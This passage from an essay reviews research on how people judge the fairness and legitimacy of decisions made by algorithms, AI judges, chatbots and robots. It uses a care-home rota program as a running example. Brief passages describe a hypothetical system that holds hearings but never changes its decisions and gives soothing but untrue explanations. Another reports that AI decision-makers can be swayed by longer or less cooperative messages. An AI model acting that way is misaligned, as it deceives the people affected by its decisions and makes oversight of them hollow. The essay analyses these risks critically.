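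In both studies, a hearing added less before an algorithm than before a human, though neither difference was statistically significant. A rough pooling of the two gives a gap of about 0.17 points, on the border of statistical significance. Chen and colleagues conclude that people don't regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless, and the second study supports this. So a hearing before a machine counts for something, but probably less than one before a person.

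The researchers also asked what readers believed about the judge, and estimated how much of the gap in the second study each belief explained. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of it, and beliefs about thoroughness (whether the judge considered all the relevant facts) for 27.3%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and whether John had a good chance to make his case for only 2.0%. Readers apparently rated the algorithm lower because they expected it to make mistakes or miss relevant facts, even though the story described it as reliable. That fits the instrumental account and suggests that the gap could shrink as people come to trust machines' decisions.

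This analysis is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. The researchers could randomly assign the judge but not the readers' beliefs, and someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may give it low marks for accuracy, thoroughness and fairness alike. The question about voice asked readers to guess how a fictional man felt. The 2% applies only to the gap between the algorithm's ratings and the human's, and hearings raised the ratings of both.

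Later researchers have found the gap again in courts, but not everywhere. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, report that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, both in procedure and in how the judge treated people. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, told 329 participants that either a human lecturer or an AI had allocated their university course topics. Their reactions depended on whether the outcome was favourable, not on who had decided. People may expect more of a judge than of someone who allocates course topics.

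### Speaking up to a boss that is a program

Unlike John, who has every reason to talk, an employee often has a reason to keep quiet, because the person she would criticise sets her pay.

In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues ran three experiments on a Chinese online research platform. Participants imagined working under either an algorithm called Leaoid or a human manager with a common Chinese name. In both cases, the leader controlled their tasks, appraisals and pay, had made a plan that needed improving, and was asking staff for their views. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to speak up.

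| Experiment | To the algorithm | To the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1: three jobs (factory, driving, sales), 186 people | 7.13 | 6.70 |
| 2: unfair division of work, 99 people | 7.15 | 6.26 |
| 2: quarrels within the team, 99 people | 6.96 | 6.63 (not significant) |
| 3: a flawed investment plan, 453 people | 7.26 | 6.96 |

People were more willing to speak up to the algorithm than to the human manager, though the difference was small in the first and third experiments (a Cohen's d of about 0.3). It was larger, nearly 0.6, when the problem was the division of work, which Wang and colleagues class as a "cognitive" task. They found no reliable difference for the "emotional" task of calming a quarrelling team. They suggest that people doubt whether an algorithm can handle feelings, but the difference seems to have narrowed mostly because people found it easier to talk to a human manager about a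 quarrel than about how that manager shares out work. Willingness to speak to the human was 0.37 points higher for quarrels than for workloads, while willingness to speak to the algorithm was only 0.19 points lower.

In the third experiment, participants also rated the leader's fairness and their own psychological safety, the feeling that they could speak without suffering for it. The algorithm scored higher on both fairness (7.53 against 7.05) and safety (7.11 against 6.59). Fairness made people more willing to speak only by making them feel safer, and most of the difference in willingness to speak came from a gain in safety that did not depend on fairness.

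So these employees thought speaking to the algorithm would be less risky, because a human manager may take offence and remember it. They didn't expect the algorithm to be more respectful, or necessarily more likely to act on what they said. Lower risk is a third reason to talk to a machine, but it is little evidence of whether having talked makes anyone accept the decision.

The first experiment also described the algorithm more favourably than the human. Participants read that Leaoid was highly capable in reasoning and conversation, but only that the human had three years of experience. The third experiment described both leaders as good at analysis and communication, and the difference was smaller. Leaoid also asked for opinions, which real scheduling software seldom does. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research found lower psychological safety under AI leaders, and suggest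 that the employees in those studies were only receiving commands. A delivery rider whose rating drops the week after he complains may stop believing that he can complain to software without being penalised.

### Arguing with a working system

All of these participants read about a machine that listened. In newer experiments, people have talked to one.

For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues recruited 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person went through three procedures in random order, with a different topic each time. In the first, an AI interviewed the participant and then wrote the budget alone. In the second, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf with other agents. In the third, the participant argued directly with four AI agents playing other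 citizens, while another AI redrafted the budget during the discussion.

Participants rated arguing for themselves 0.30 standard deviations higher on procedural justice than being interviewed by an AI that then decided alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for arguing directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the interview. So people prefer the kind of machine listening that lets them answer back. But sending an agent scored almost as well on procedural justice as arguing directly, which fits poorly with the expressive account, since it implies that people should mind being absent from the discussion. Some did mind, and one complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

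An AI wrote the budget in all three procedures, so the experiment can't show whether a human listener would have done better. Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare sending an agent with talking to other humans, and respondents split evenly.

Language models can make people feel heard. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after replies from a language model than after replies from human experts (5.43 against 4.15, a large difference). But those replies offered comfort, which is much easier to accept than a decision that goes against you.

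In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), participants spent 45 minutes talking aloud with an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. A week later, they and a group of new recruits who had not been interviewed voted on the three proposals and saw the results. The researchers had arranged for every participant to lose all three votes.

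People interviewed by the machine felt more heard than the others, by 0.51 standard deviations. The interview did not significantly raise their trust in the process or their willingness to comply with the decisions, although procedural justice theory holds that people who feel heard are more likely to accept decisions. The study had only 181 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. The interviewed group had also agreed to a long interview and come back a week later, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

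Learning about other people's views did raise trust. Half of the participants saw a chart of where others stood on each proposal and could listen to clips of them explaining why. Their trust was 0.71 standard deviations higher, but this gain was much smaller among people who had also done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested and so took losing harder, which sounds a lot like Folger's frustration effect.

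### When the machine never changes its mind

Suppose the program asks about Christmas every November and never uses the answers. This is token voice, which should lose its instrumental value once people find out but might keep some expressive value, as the late hearing in the 1990 experiment did.

Research on human authorities suggests that the benefit of having a voice has limits. Chen and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Tyler on people's need to feel that their participation is not a sham. They also cite a 2002 study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones, which found that when people had little influence, actually speaking up made the procedure seem less fair. Chen and colleagues worry that someone could build a machine that holds long hearings without changing its decisions and gives soothing but untrue explanations. The danger depends on whether people would notice.

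A follow-up study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,651 people about decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the human closed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the review was minimal. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The researchers call the risk "human-washing", in which a nominal check makes a flawed process look legitimate. The thoroughness of the review made little difference even though participants had read what kind of review took place, which real defendants would rarely know.

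Job seekers also value a chance to appeal, largely regardless of how many errors it could correct. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 job seekers to choose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Offering a human re-review after a rejection made a system 15.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen. On the instrumental account, the re-review should be worth more when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejects 10%, but its value hardly changed.

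This seems to contradict the robot-court result, where beliefs about accuracy mattered most, but both can be right. People may judge a machine mainly on its competence and still want the right to object for its own sake. Wang and colleagues note simpler explanations too: applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many errors, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. These applicants were also choosing an appeal to a human, so the result shows less about the value of objecting to a machine.

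The experiment by Fulay and colleagues comes closest to a live test of token voice, since nothing participants said could have changed the result. In interviews afterwards, some expressed suspicion. One thought the process might be "rigged", and another doubted that the vote percentages were real until they heard their own recording in the chart and concluded that it showed real participants. The participants were real, but the researchers had chosen which ones to show so that the majority always opposed the viewer. Hearing that their own contribution had been included thus helped to ease a justified suspicion.

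Others judged whether anyone had listened by the result. One participant said that when a vote went their way "they must have listened", and that if it failed they wouldn't feel heard. Anyone who reasons like this will sometimes be wrong, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not a system weighed the objection. Maria can't tell from one Christmas whether the system weighed hers, though she could compare her experience with her colleagues'.

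None of these researchers had people object week after week to a system that never changes its decisions, so we don't know how quickly people would realize that objecting is useless, or whether they would then resist or just stop objecting. If they stopped, an employer could easily mistake their silence for contentment. HKUST Business Review's *Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI* describes six experiments in which people accepted negative judgements more readily from AI than from humans, and it warns that people may be less inclined to question or appeal AI judgements. If few people object, even fewer will learn that objecting is useless.

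*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a test based on whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy, rather than on impressions. Token voice can show people how to object and give them a fake explanation, but it never provides a remedy. An employer could check this by counting how many objections changed a decision. A count of zero over thousands of decisions would be strong evidence that the voice was token.

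A high count wouldn't prove that the system was listening well, either. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026), from an Irish public-interest law group, reports that even the models that were hardest to persuade were markedly sensitive to the quality of the arguments. This could favour people who can afford experienced lawyers or better AI tools. Larger models were somewhat harder to persuade, and some of the smaller ones that resisted seemed to do so because they had trouble evaluating the arguments.

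Anthis and colleagues found a cruder version of the problem in 5,947 budget discussions they ran among AI agents alone. Agents pulled the final budget further towards their side when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference. A rota program with the same weakness would favour workers who wrote longer messages when it decided who got Christmas off.

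## Neutrality and respect: how a machine's treatment of people is judged

Maria's colleagues would probably not suspect the rota program of favouritism, even if it gave Christmas off to whoever wrote the longest message. A human supervisor has friends on the staff, old grudges and her own Christmas plans. The program has none of these, so people may assume it is neutral before it has made any decisions, but they are less ready to assume that it respects them.

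### Why people expect machines to be neutral

People tend to expect machines to be consistent and free of self-interest, which together sound a lot like neutrality. A program that ranks staff by how many Christmases they have worked will do it the same way on a Monday morning and at the end of a double shift. It also gains nothing from a bonus or a day off, and gifts can't influence its decisions.

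A program can be consistent and have no interests of its own and still make unfair decisions. It can apply the same biased rule to everyone. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) notes that human prejudice can get into the data that developers use to train a system, and that some computer-vision programs have failed to recognise people of colour. A program with no interests of its own may also serve the interests of whoever bought it. A delivery app gains nothing by sending a rider up a steep hill for low pay, but the company that owns the app does.

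People seem to give machines the most credit where they already distrust the humans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment on traffic policing in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that their local police force had too few Black officers. They also describe a study in which students thought an admissions algorithm was fairer and less biased than a university's admissions committee.

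People may see a machine as less neutral because of how it behaves. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* reports a live game in which a robot gave players unequal support. The players trusted the robot less, and how fair they judged it to be depended on when it acted unfairly.

### Enforcing a rule and deciding what is right

Some of the care home's rules leave little to argue about, such as the legal limit on weekly working hours, but people can disagree about whether a parent's Christmas matters more than a single person's. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call upholding a rule that someone else has settled "moral compliance", and working out what the rule should be "moral decision-making". Earlier research had mostly found that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues suspected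 that people might prefer a machine for moral compliance, because the usual danger in enforcement is that the enforcer has a reason to ignore violations.

In four of the five experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI called Evalu8 or a human executive in charge of checking that the company behaved ethically. Both had completed the same ethics training, and their jobs were described in the same words. The story also made clear that the company could profit by cheating. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy from the company on a seven-point scale. In the bank experiment, the rating also covered how appropriate they found the arrangement.

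| What the company sold | Participants | AI in charge | Executive in charge | Difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Banking | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| Shoes again, nothing said about the checker's past | 601, shared with the row below | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 (borderline) |
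| Shoes again, checker had put profit before ethics | | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 (borderline) |

The company with the AI did better every time, usually by a modest margin. In the bank experiment, participants also thought the AI was less likely than the executive to have ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36 out of 7), and this belief statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage.

The final two rows come from an experiment that tested this explanation. If people prefer the AI because they suspect the executive's motives, telling them that both had already put money ahead of ethics should close the gap, but the gap stayed the same size. Nyilasy and colleagues reply that participants still suspected the executive more than an AI with an identical record (5.34 against 4.84), so the experiment never made the two equally suspect. That is a fair defence, but it means the evidence for the explanation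 is mostly a correlation between people's opinion of the checker's motives and their opinion of the company.

The executives in these stories also had an unusually strong temptation, since their pay depended on the firm's profits. The fifth experiment dropped the word "executive" and gave the human a name, Everett. In it, 302 Americans moved a slider between Everett and the AI, Evalu8, to show which they thought would lead to more ethical results, with 100 meaning the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce rules the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be (d = 0.34).

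So people found the machine more suitable for enforcement than for judgement. But 46.9 is too close to the midpoint to show a preference for either candidate, and individual answers varied widely. The AI no longer had the clear lead it had in the earlier experiments. That lead may depend on comparing the machine with somebody who is paid to be lenient, or on participants never seeing the two side by side.

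When participants explained their answers, 35% of those considering enforcement mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering moral decisions. In the moral decisions group, 52% wrote that moral questions were too emotional, subjective or complex for a machine.

These participants all judged a company from outside, and none had to follow Evalu8's orders. A customer buying shoes has little reason to mind how strictly a program treats the factory, but a supplier that loses its contract because a program found a missing form might mind.

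### What a program can't count

A rota program can count how many Christmases Maria has worked. It might even have a box to tick for visiting relatives, but it probably has nowhere to record that her son last visited three years ago.

In 2020 the management researchers David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon argued that people see algorithms as reductive, meaning that they expect an algorithm to consider only what it can measure about a person. If they are right, considering the same few facts about everybody helps make a program look neutral but also makes it look unfair, because those facts may leave out what a person thinks is most important about them.

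This would explain why people's opinions of algorithms depend so much on the task. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Rosanna Nagtegaal in which public employees thought algorithms were fairer than humans for simple tasks, and humans fairer for complex tasks that are hard to put into numbers. A 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee found that people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at scheduling shifts but less fair at hiring. Scheduling is a simple task in this sense, but it becomes more complex when a worker has a reason that the form didn't anticipate.

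Hermstrüwer and Langenbach ran an experiment with 1,598 Americans. Each participant read about three government decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they would find work. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four procedures for making these decisions. Participants rated the procedure's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

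| Who made the decision | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who analysed every case and also saw an algorithm's assessment | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relied on the algorithm and analysed only some cases | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone, which no human could override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The differences are small. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report effect sizes as r, where 0.1 is small by convention. The difference between the human alone and the algorithm alone is 0.068, and the largest in the table is 0.155. Even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale.

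Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the human alone, so a fear of mistakes can't explain why they found it less fair. In the robot-court experiments, by contrast, expected mistakes accounted for a good part of the fairness gap. Reductiveness is a plausible explanation here. The procedure that did best had a person look at every case, with the chance to notice what the algorithm had missed.

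But the third row of the table doesn't fit that explanation well. An official who usually accepts the algorithm's assessment won't notice much about anybody, yet participants thought this procedure about as fair as a human working alone. They gave the lowest score to the only procedure that nobody could overrule. They may just have wanted somebody to be able to step in, whether or not that person ever considered the whole case. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because participants weren't asked whether they found the algorithm reductive.

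The distinction would matter to the care home. If staff want someone who could step in, the managers can satisfy them by announcing that the deputy manager can overrule the rota, even if she never does. That comes uncomfortably close to the "human-washing" that Chen and colleagues warned about. But if staff want someone to consider the three years, she has to read the messages.

Ratings were lower overall in the policing scenario, where participants also judged human decisions more harshly. This fits the red-light camera case, since people value a program's neutrality most when the alternative is a person whose discretion worries them.

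### Robin and Bobbybot

*To whom am I speaking?* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge a machine that deals with them directly, using an online police chat. In the study, 640 people in the UK read about Jane, who comes home to find either graffiti on the property or her flat burgled, and reports it through live chat on the police website. For half of the participants the operator was a person called Robin, and for the rest it was a chatbot called Bobbybot. Both typed the same words, took the details, kept Jane waiting for five minutes and were polite throughout. At the end, the police either promised to send an officer as soon as possible or only recorded the crime.

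Participants rated the chat with Robin as fairer than the one with Bobbybot, by 0.32 standard deviations on a scale that covered respect, impartiality and listening. They also rated Robin's outcome as fairer (by 0.27) and expected Jane to be more satisfied with Robin. When the crime was graffiti, they thought it was about as fair for Robin to only record it as for Bobbybot to send an officer.

The paper's abstract, by contrast, reports no significant difference between human and chatbot on interpersonal treatment or neutrality. The main results don't test those two qualities separately, but ratings on the overall scale, which includes both, were clearly higher with Robin. A separate question asked whether the police had decided on the facts, which is close to the definition of neutrality, and the odds of a higher rating there were about 1.5 times greater with Robin. Bradford and colleagues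 had predicted the opposite, since people are thought to see machines as more factual. They suspect that participants who preferred Robin in general rated him higher on everything.

The human's lead may also be somewhat inflated. Of the 320 people who read Robin's polite, competent police chat, 65, or one in five, thought he was a machine, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis. Nobody mistook Bobbybot for a person, so all 320 of its readers stayed in. People who found Robin's messages cold and mechanical were probably more likely to take him for a bot, so removing them would leave readers who liked him more.

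#### Explanations and assurances

An explanation helps to show neutrality. A supervisor who tells a carer "you're working because you had last Christmas off, and so did the other two on the list" gives him a rule he can check against the other two. If she gives no reason, he has to guess whether her feelings about him affected the decision.

Readers of the police chat thought that Robin had explained what the police would do more clearly than Bobbybot had, although the explanations were identical. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times greater for Robin. People may find the same explanation less persuasive from a program if they doubt that it understands what it is saying. So a machine's ability to produce endless explanations may do less to make it look neutral than one would expect.

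Telling people that a process is fair doesn't seem to make them think it fairer. Esch and colleagues ran their experiment on allocating course topics in 39 real university courses over four semesters, and told some of the courses that the allocation process was fair. Students in those courses thought the process no fairer than students who had been told nothing, because the statement gave them nothing to check. In the robot-court experiments, readers could check some decisions by following them on a flowchart, and they rated those decisions fairer whether a human or an algorithm had made them.

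### Respect from something that can't respect you

In Tyler and Lind's relational model of authority, people care about polite treatment because they take it as a sign that they belong and are valued. This seems to require a speaker who can notice what they do. If the care home's manager thanks Maria for working three Christmases in a row, she learns that somebody noticed. She doesn't learn this from the rota program, whose thanks come from a template a developer wrote or from a language model that produced the words usual in such a message.

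Bradford and colleagues argue that a police officer can affirm that a burglary victim is a member of the community because the officer is a moral agent, someone with obligations who can recognise another person's standing. People who don't believe a chatbot can do this may find its courtesy meaningless. Older research on speed cameras and similar systems is consistent with this. Drivers can find automated enforcement less fair than a police officer even when it is more accurate, apparently because they are told they are offenders without any courtesy to soften the message.

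There are also reasons to think that a machine's manners could matter. Maria might credit her managers for a considerate message even if she doesn't think the program cares about her, just as someone might take a kind letter from a hospital as a sign that the hospital is decent. And even if a program can't respect her, it can't look down on her either. Research on service robots has found that people feel less embarrassed in front of a robot than a person because they don't think it is forming an opinion of them.

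In the police-chat study, the chatbot got less credit than the human for the same courtesy. Yet people who thought Jane had been treated fairly also thought the outcome was fairer, and this link was about as strong for the chatbot as for the human. Bradford and colleagues conclude that people notice fair and unfair treatment by machines but start from a lower opinion of them. On that view, people would rate a rude chatbot even lower.

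#### The sign and the robot

In *Pr. Valentina Pitardi* (2025), an interview published by the French business school SKEMA, the marketing researcher Valentina Pitardi describes experiments in which people were less likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a human. Pitardi attributes this to interactional justice, her field's term for how respectfully someone treats you while dealing with you. People didn't feel that the robot had treated them with the respect and dignity they would expect from a person.

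Her example is being asked to keep quiet in a classroom so that everyone can hear the teacher. People accept this small sacrifice when the request comes from someone who knows what it is like to make one. The request feels impersonal and unfair when it comes from a robot, which has never had to make such a sacrifice.

In one experiment, people followed a sign more readily than a robot. A sign has even less regard for people than a robot does, so lack of regard can't fully explain the result. Perhaps people don't expect respect from a sign, but compare a robot that speaks in a friendly voice with a person and find it lacking. Habit may also play a part, since people have obeyed signs since childhood. Pitardi's team found that the robot's novelty didn't explain the result, but this doesn't rule out habit, because people can find robots familiar without having obeyed them for decades.

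People complied more with the robot than with the human in one situation, when an instruction gave priority to families or older people in a way that felt discriminatory. This was apparently because they didn't think a programmed machine could discriminate on purpose. So a machine can have an advantage when people would suspect a human of mistreating them deliberately. Pitardi doesn't recommend that companies exploit this advantage, since it depends on people feeling mistreated.

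The interview gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to know how strong any of this evidence is. The experiments took place in Britain and online with British, American and Canadian participants.

#### Does it help to look human?

If people don't feel respected by a machine because they think no one is there, giving it a name, a face and some warmth might help. Designers often try to encourage anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things, but Pitardi's team found that it made no difference to compliance. People resisted a robot's instructions regardless of how human it looked, whether it seemed male or female, and how intelligent it appeared.

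*When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 258 and 248 employees, in which participants imagined an algorithmic manager that broke a promise. Some promises were transactional, which in this field usually means they concerned pay and other concrete exchanges. Others were relational, which usually means they concerned things like support and loyalty. Employees thought the outcome was less fair when the promise was transactional, especially if the manager had few human-like traits. In the second experiment, they also saw such a manager as more rigid, and those who saw more rigidity saw less fairness.

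Fousiani and colleagues measured the fairness of the outcome and didn't compare the algorithm with a human manager. So their results suggest only that a bit of warmth makes a machine look less inflexible after it has disappointed somebody, not that human-like machines seem more respectful. Pitardi could also be right that warmth doesn't make people more willing to take orders from a machine.

Making a manager program seem human also isn't obviously good for the employee. If a manager program called Sam fails to pay a promised bonus, the worker is owed the same money as if the program had no name. Fousiani and colleagues worry that encouraging employees to treat algorithmic managers as people could undermine accountability. MacCoun raised the same objection about courtesy from human authorities.

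### Polite robots and pushy ones

Robots that share space with the public have to get people to move, wait or go elsewhere, and designers have to choose how firmly the robots should ask. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive online experiment on this choice, in which 335 people imagined being under time pressure at a lift too small to share with a humanoid delivery robot. Participants were first led to expect either a submissive or an assertive robot. The robot then either appealed politely for priority or commanded it, and either went in first or waited for the next ride.

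Participants accepted the robot less when it gave a command or went in first. When a robot that they expected to be assertive asked politely, most participants let it go ahead. Politeness helped less when they expected the robot to be submissive.

Babel and colleagues take this to mean that people see robots as inferiors and may need to change that view if service robots are to do their jobs. The result also suggests that politeness may convey little respect when it comes from a servant, who is expected to be polite, and more when it comes from somebody who could have pushed past. If so, machines will have difficulty conveying respect as long as people think of them as appliances, even if their manners improve.

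The problem is more acute with security robots because they are presented as having some public authority. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) applies interactional and distributive fairness, which research on human authorities has long treated as central, to autonomous security robots.

On two Sunday afternoons, researchers in Sydney placed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of a main exit of a public building to see how people would respond. It blocked the way to the door and the button that opened it, but left enough room for determined people to get past. Another exit was 30 metres away. The robot worked by itself, using cameras to find and follow faces, and told people in a low voice that the exit was closed and that they should use the other one. The researchers didn't recruit anyone in advance, so that people wouldn't obey the robot just to please a scientist who had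 briefed them.

In the milder version, the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other exit. In the aggressive version, it had no sign. If someone kept walking towards the door, it made itself taller and spread its arms, moving faster if the person approached faster. Of 48 people, 29 (60%) complied. On a five-point scale, people rated the aggressive version as more aggressive (2.35 against 1.73, d = 0.57), though neither score is high, and two people thought it looked cute.

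Aggression evidently didn't help, but it is unclear whether it did harm. With so few people, the drop from 78% to 60% falls just short of statistical significance. The milder robot was also the only one with a sign, and if Pitardi is right that people obey signs more than robots, the sign alone could explain the difference.

People who obeyed the aggressive robot rated it as slightly less aggressive than those who disobeyed did, and the researchers suggest that trust, rather than fear, made people comply. But the robot spread its arms only at people who had ignored its first instruction, so those who turned round straight away never saw its most aggressive behaviour.

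The study's finding that people who obeyed felt safer is also uncertain, because the safety question's scale labelled 5 "extremely unsafe". People who obeyed scored higher than those who didn't (2.92 against 2.33), so if participants followed that label, those who obeyed felt less safe.

Many of the people who complied may have been acting on information rather than obeying anyone. Someone who believes the statement "This exit is closed" will go to the other door whether it comes from a robot, a sign or a stranger. Making such a statement may be the easiest way for a robot to redirect people, but it is closer to advice than to an order, and it would fail as soon as somebody saw another person walk out through the supposedly closed exit.

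### Readers and recipients

People credit machines with neutrality more readily than with respect. They see a program as having no favourites and nothing to gain, at least when the rule is settled and a human in its place would have a reason to bend it. They see it as less neutral when a decision depends on things it can't count, and the police-chat study found no neutrality advantage for the machine. The evidence that a machine can match a person on respect is weaker. A chatbot got less credit than a human for identical courtesy, and Pitardi's attempts to make robots more acceptable by changing their appearance failed.

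Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading about somebody else. The studies by Nyilasy, Hermstrüwer, Fousiani, Bradford and their colleagues used written stories, and the lift existed only on a screen. In the experiments with reported results where people certainly dealt with a machine or its supposed decision, the students with course topics didn't care whether an AI had chosen for them, the game players minded when a robot treated them unequally, and most people at the exit took the other door. Nobody asked the people at the exit whether the robot had treated them with respect.

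Studies that use written stories may exaggerate the importance of who is deciding, because the word "human" or "chatbot" is one of the few details the reader gets. In the trials with real police, scripted courtesy changed opinions less than it had in imagined encounters. A worker who deals with the same program every day will learn how it treats her, and her opinion of it could end up better or worse than a reader's first guess. She may stop caring that its thanks can't be sincere if it gets her hours right for a year.

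## The right to give orders: appointment, competence and control of rewards

Suppose a man visiting his mother at the care home asks the staff about their Christmas plans. He listens to everyone, thanks them, applies one rule to all of them and pins up a rota. The procedure is fair, but nobody would follow the rota, because he is a visitor. If the deputy manager pinned up the same rota, the staff would grumble but turn up for their shifts.

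Legitimacy can come from how an authority got its position as well as from fair treatment. The sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, classified authority by what people think justifies it: long custom, a leader's exceptional personal qualities, or rules about who may hold an office and what the holder may order. The deputy manager can write rotas because the care home's rules give that power to whoever has her job, so she would lose it if she resigned, however fair she was.

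Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman isolated the effect of how a monitor is chosen in a 2011 experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers. The farmers played a game in which they could contribute money to a common fund, and a monitor could punish people who gave too little. Some groups elected their monitor, and others had one picked by lottery. The farmers responded more to elected monitors, although both kinds had the same power to punish.

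An employer buys a rota program and tells the staff by email, without holding a vote. If staff see the program's authority as justified, it is probably because their managers chose it or because it does the job well.

### Robot leaders with and without a justification

Experiments that put robots in charge have produced contradictory results. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), people in one experiment complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the human experimenter. In another, people working with a human and a robot followed whichever had the authority. But in a third, by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, people were more likely to go along with a robot that had no authority.

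Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024), in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed using power as the concept that ties such scattered findings together. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, argue that power alone doesn't explain them, because a robot's power leads to compliance only if people accept it as legitimate, so two robots with the same powers can get quite different responses.

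Cao and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 431 people in total. Participants worked online with a virtual robot and made allocation decisions with no certain answer. They answered on a continuous scale, so they could go part of the way towards what a leader wanted. The researchers defined power as control of resources. The party with power was the leader, controlled the final decision and allocated the bonus.

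Two of the experiments varied whether the robot or a human had the power, and what explanation, if any, participants got for it. Some explanations made the power look legitimate and others made it look illegitimate, drawing on competence and procedural fairness. At the care home, a similar explanation would be that the rota program got the job because it had done well in a trial, or because the managers had compared several programs by an open process.

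People complied more with the robot when its power was legitimate than when it was illegitimate. The robot controlled the bonus in both cases, so that control can't explain the difference.

But competence is a less convincing test of legitimacy than procedural fairness. When a decision has no certain answer, a competent leader's opinion is useful information, and someone who follows it may just be taking good advice. French and Raven call this expert power. A fair procedure for choosing the leader gives people much less reason to think the leader is correct, so compliance that depends on the procedure is better evidence that they accept the leader's right to decide.

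In the remaining experiment, Cao and colleagues gave no justification and tested whether people would form their own view of the leader's legitimacy in a more realistic collaboration. Participants thought a robot leader was less legitimate than a human one, and this accounted for their lower compliance with the robot.

That last step has the same weakness as the robot-court study's analysis of beliefs, because someone who dislikes robots might both rate one as illegitimate and ignore it. The other two experiments help because they changed the justification directly, and compliance changed with it.

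Some of the participants' attitudes also changed less than their behaviour. If people comply because they believe a leader is entitled to lead, their opinions ought to change too. Cao and colleagues' explanations were fairly weak, which may be why they had little effect on opinions. The experiments also used a simulated workplace with a robot on a screen, and the groups were fairly small, with 431 people spread over three experiments.

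*Power to the Robots!?* (Shanks, Scott and colleagues, 2021) also found, in four studies, that consumers were less willing to deal with care teams led by a robot, although this reluctance was weaker among people who accept hierarchy. *Who's the Boss?* (Pu, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that children gave a "teacher" robot autonomy but expected a "classmate" robot to behave as a peer and a "mentee" robot to defer to them. Perhaps children already know what a teacher may tell them to do, while adults have no such expectations of a robot team leader.

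### Pepper as experimenter and as helper

Saunderson and Nejat's 2021 experiment in Science Robotics seems to point the other way. They distinguish formal authority, which comes from a role such as boss or teacher, from real authority, which is control over decisions, often about rewards and punishments.

Thirty-two people aged 18 to 41 were randomly split into two equal groups. For one group, the experimenter was Pepper, a humanoid robot about the height of a child. For the other, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes the sessions Pepper ran. A participant knocked, the robot called "please come in", and the participant found no human in the room. Saunderson, watching through a camera, saw most people look uncomfortable for between thirty seconds and two minutes.

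Participants then worked on memory tasks and puzzles that were hard enough to make them want help. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far the suggestion had changed their answer. As a helper, Pepper persuaded both men and women about 60% of the time. As the experimenter, it persuaded women about 45% of the time and men about 25%.

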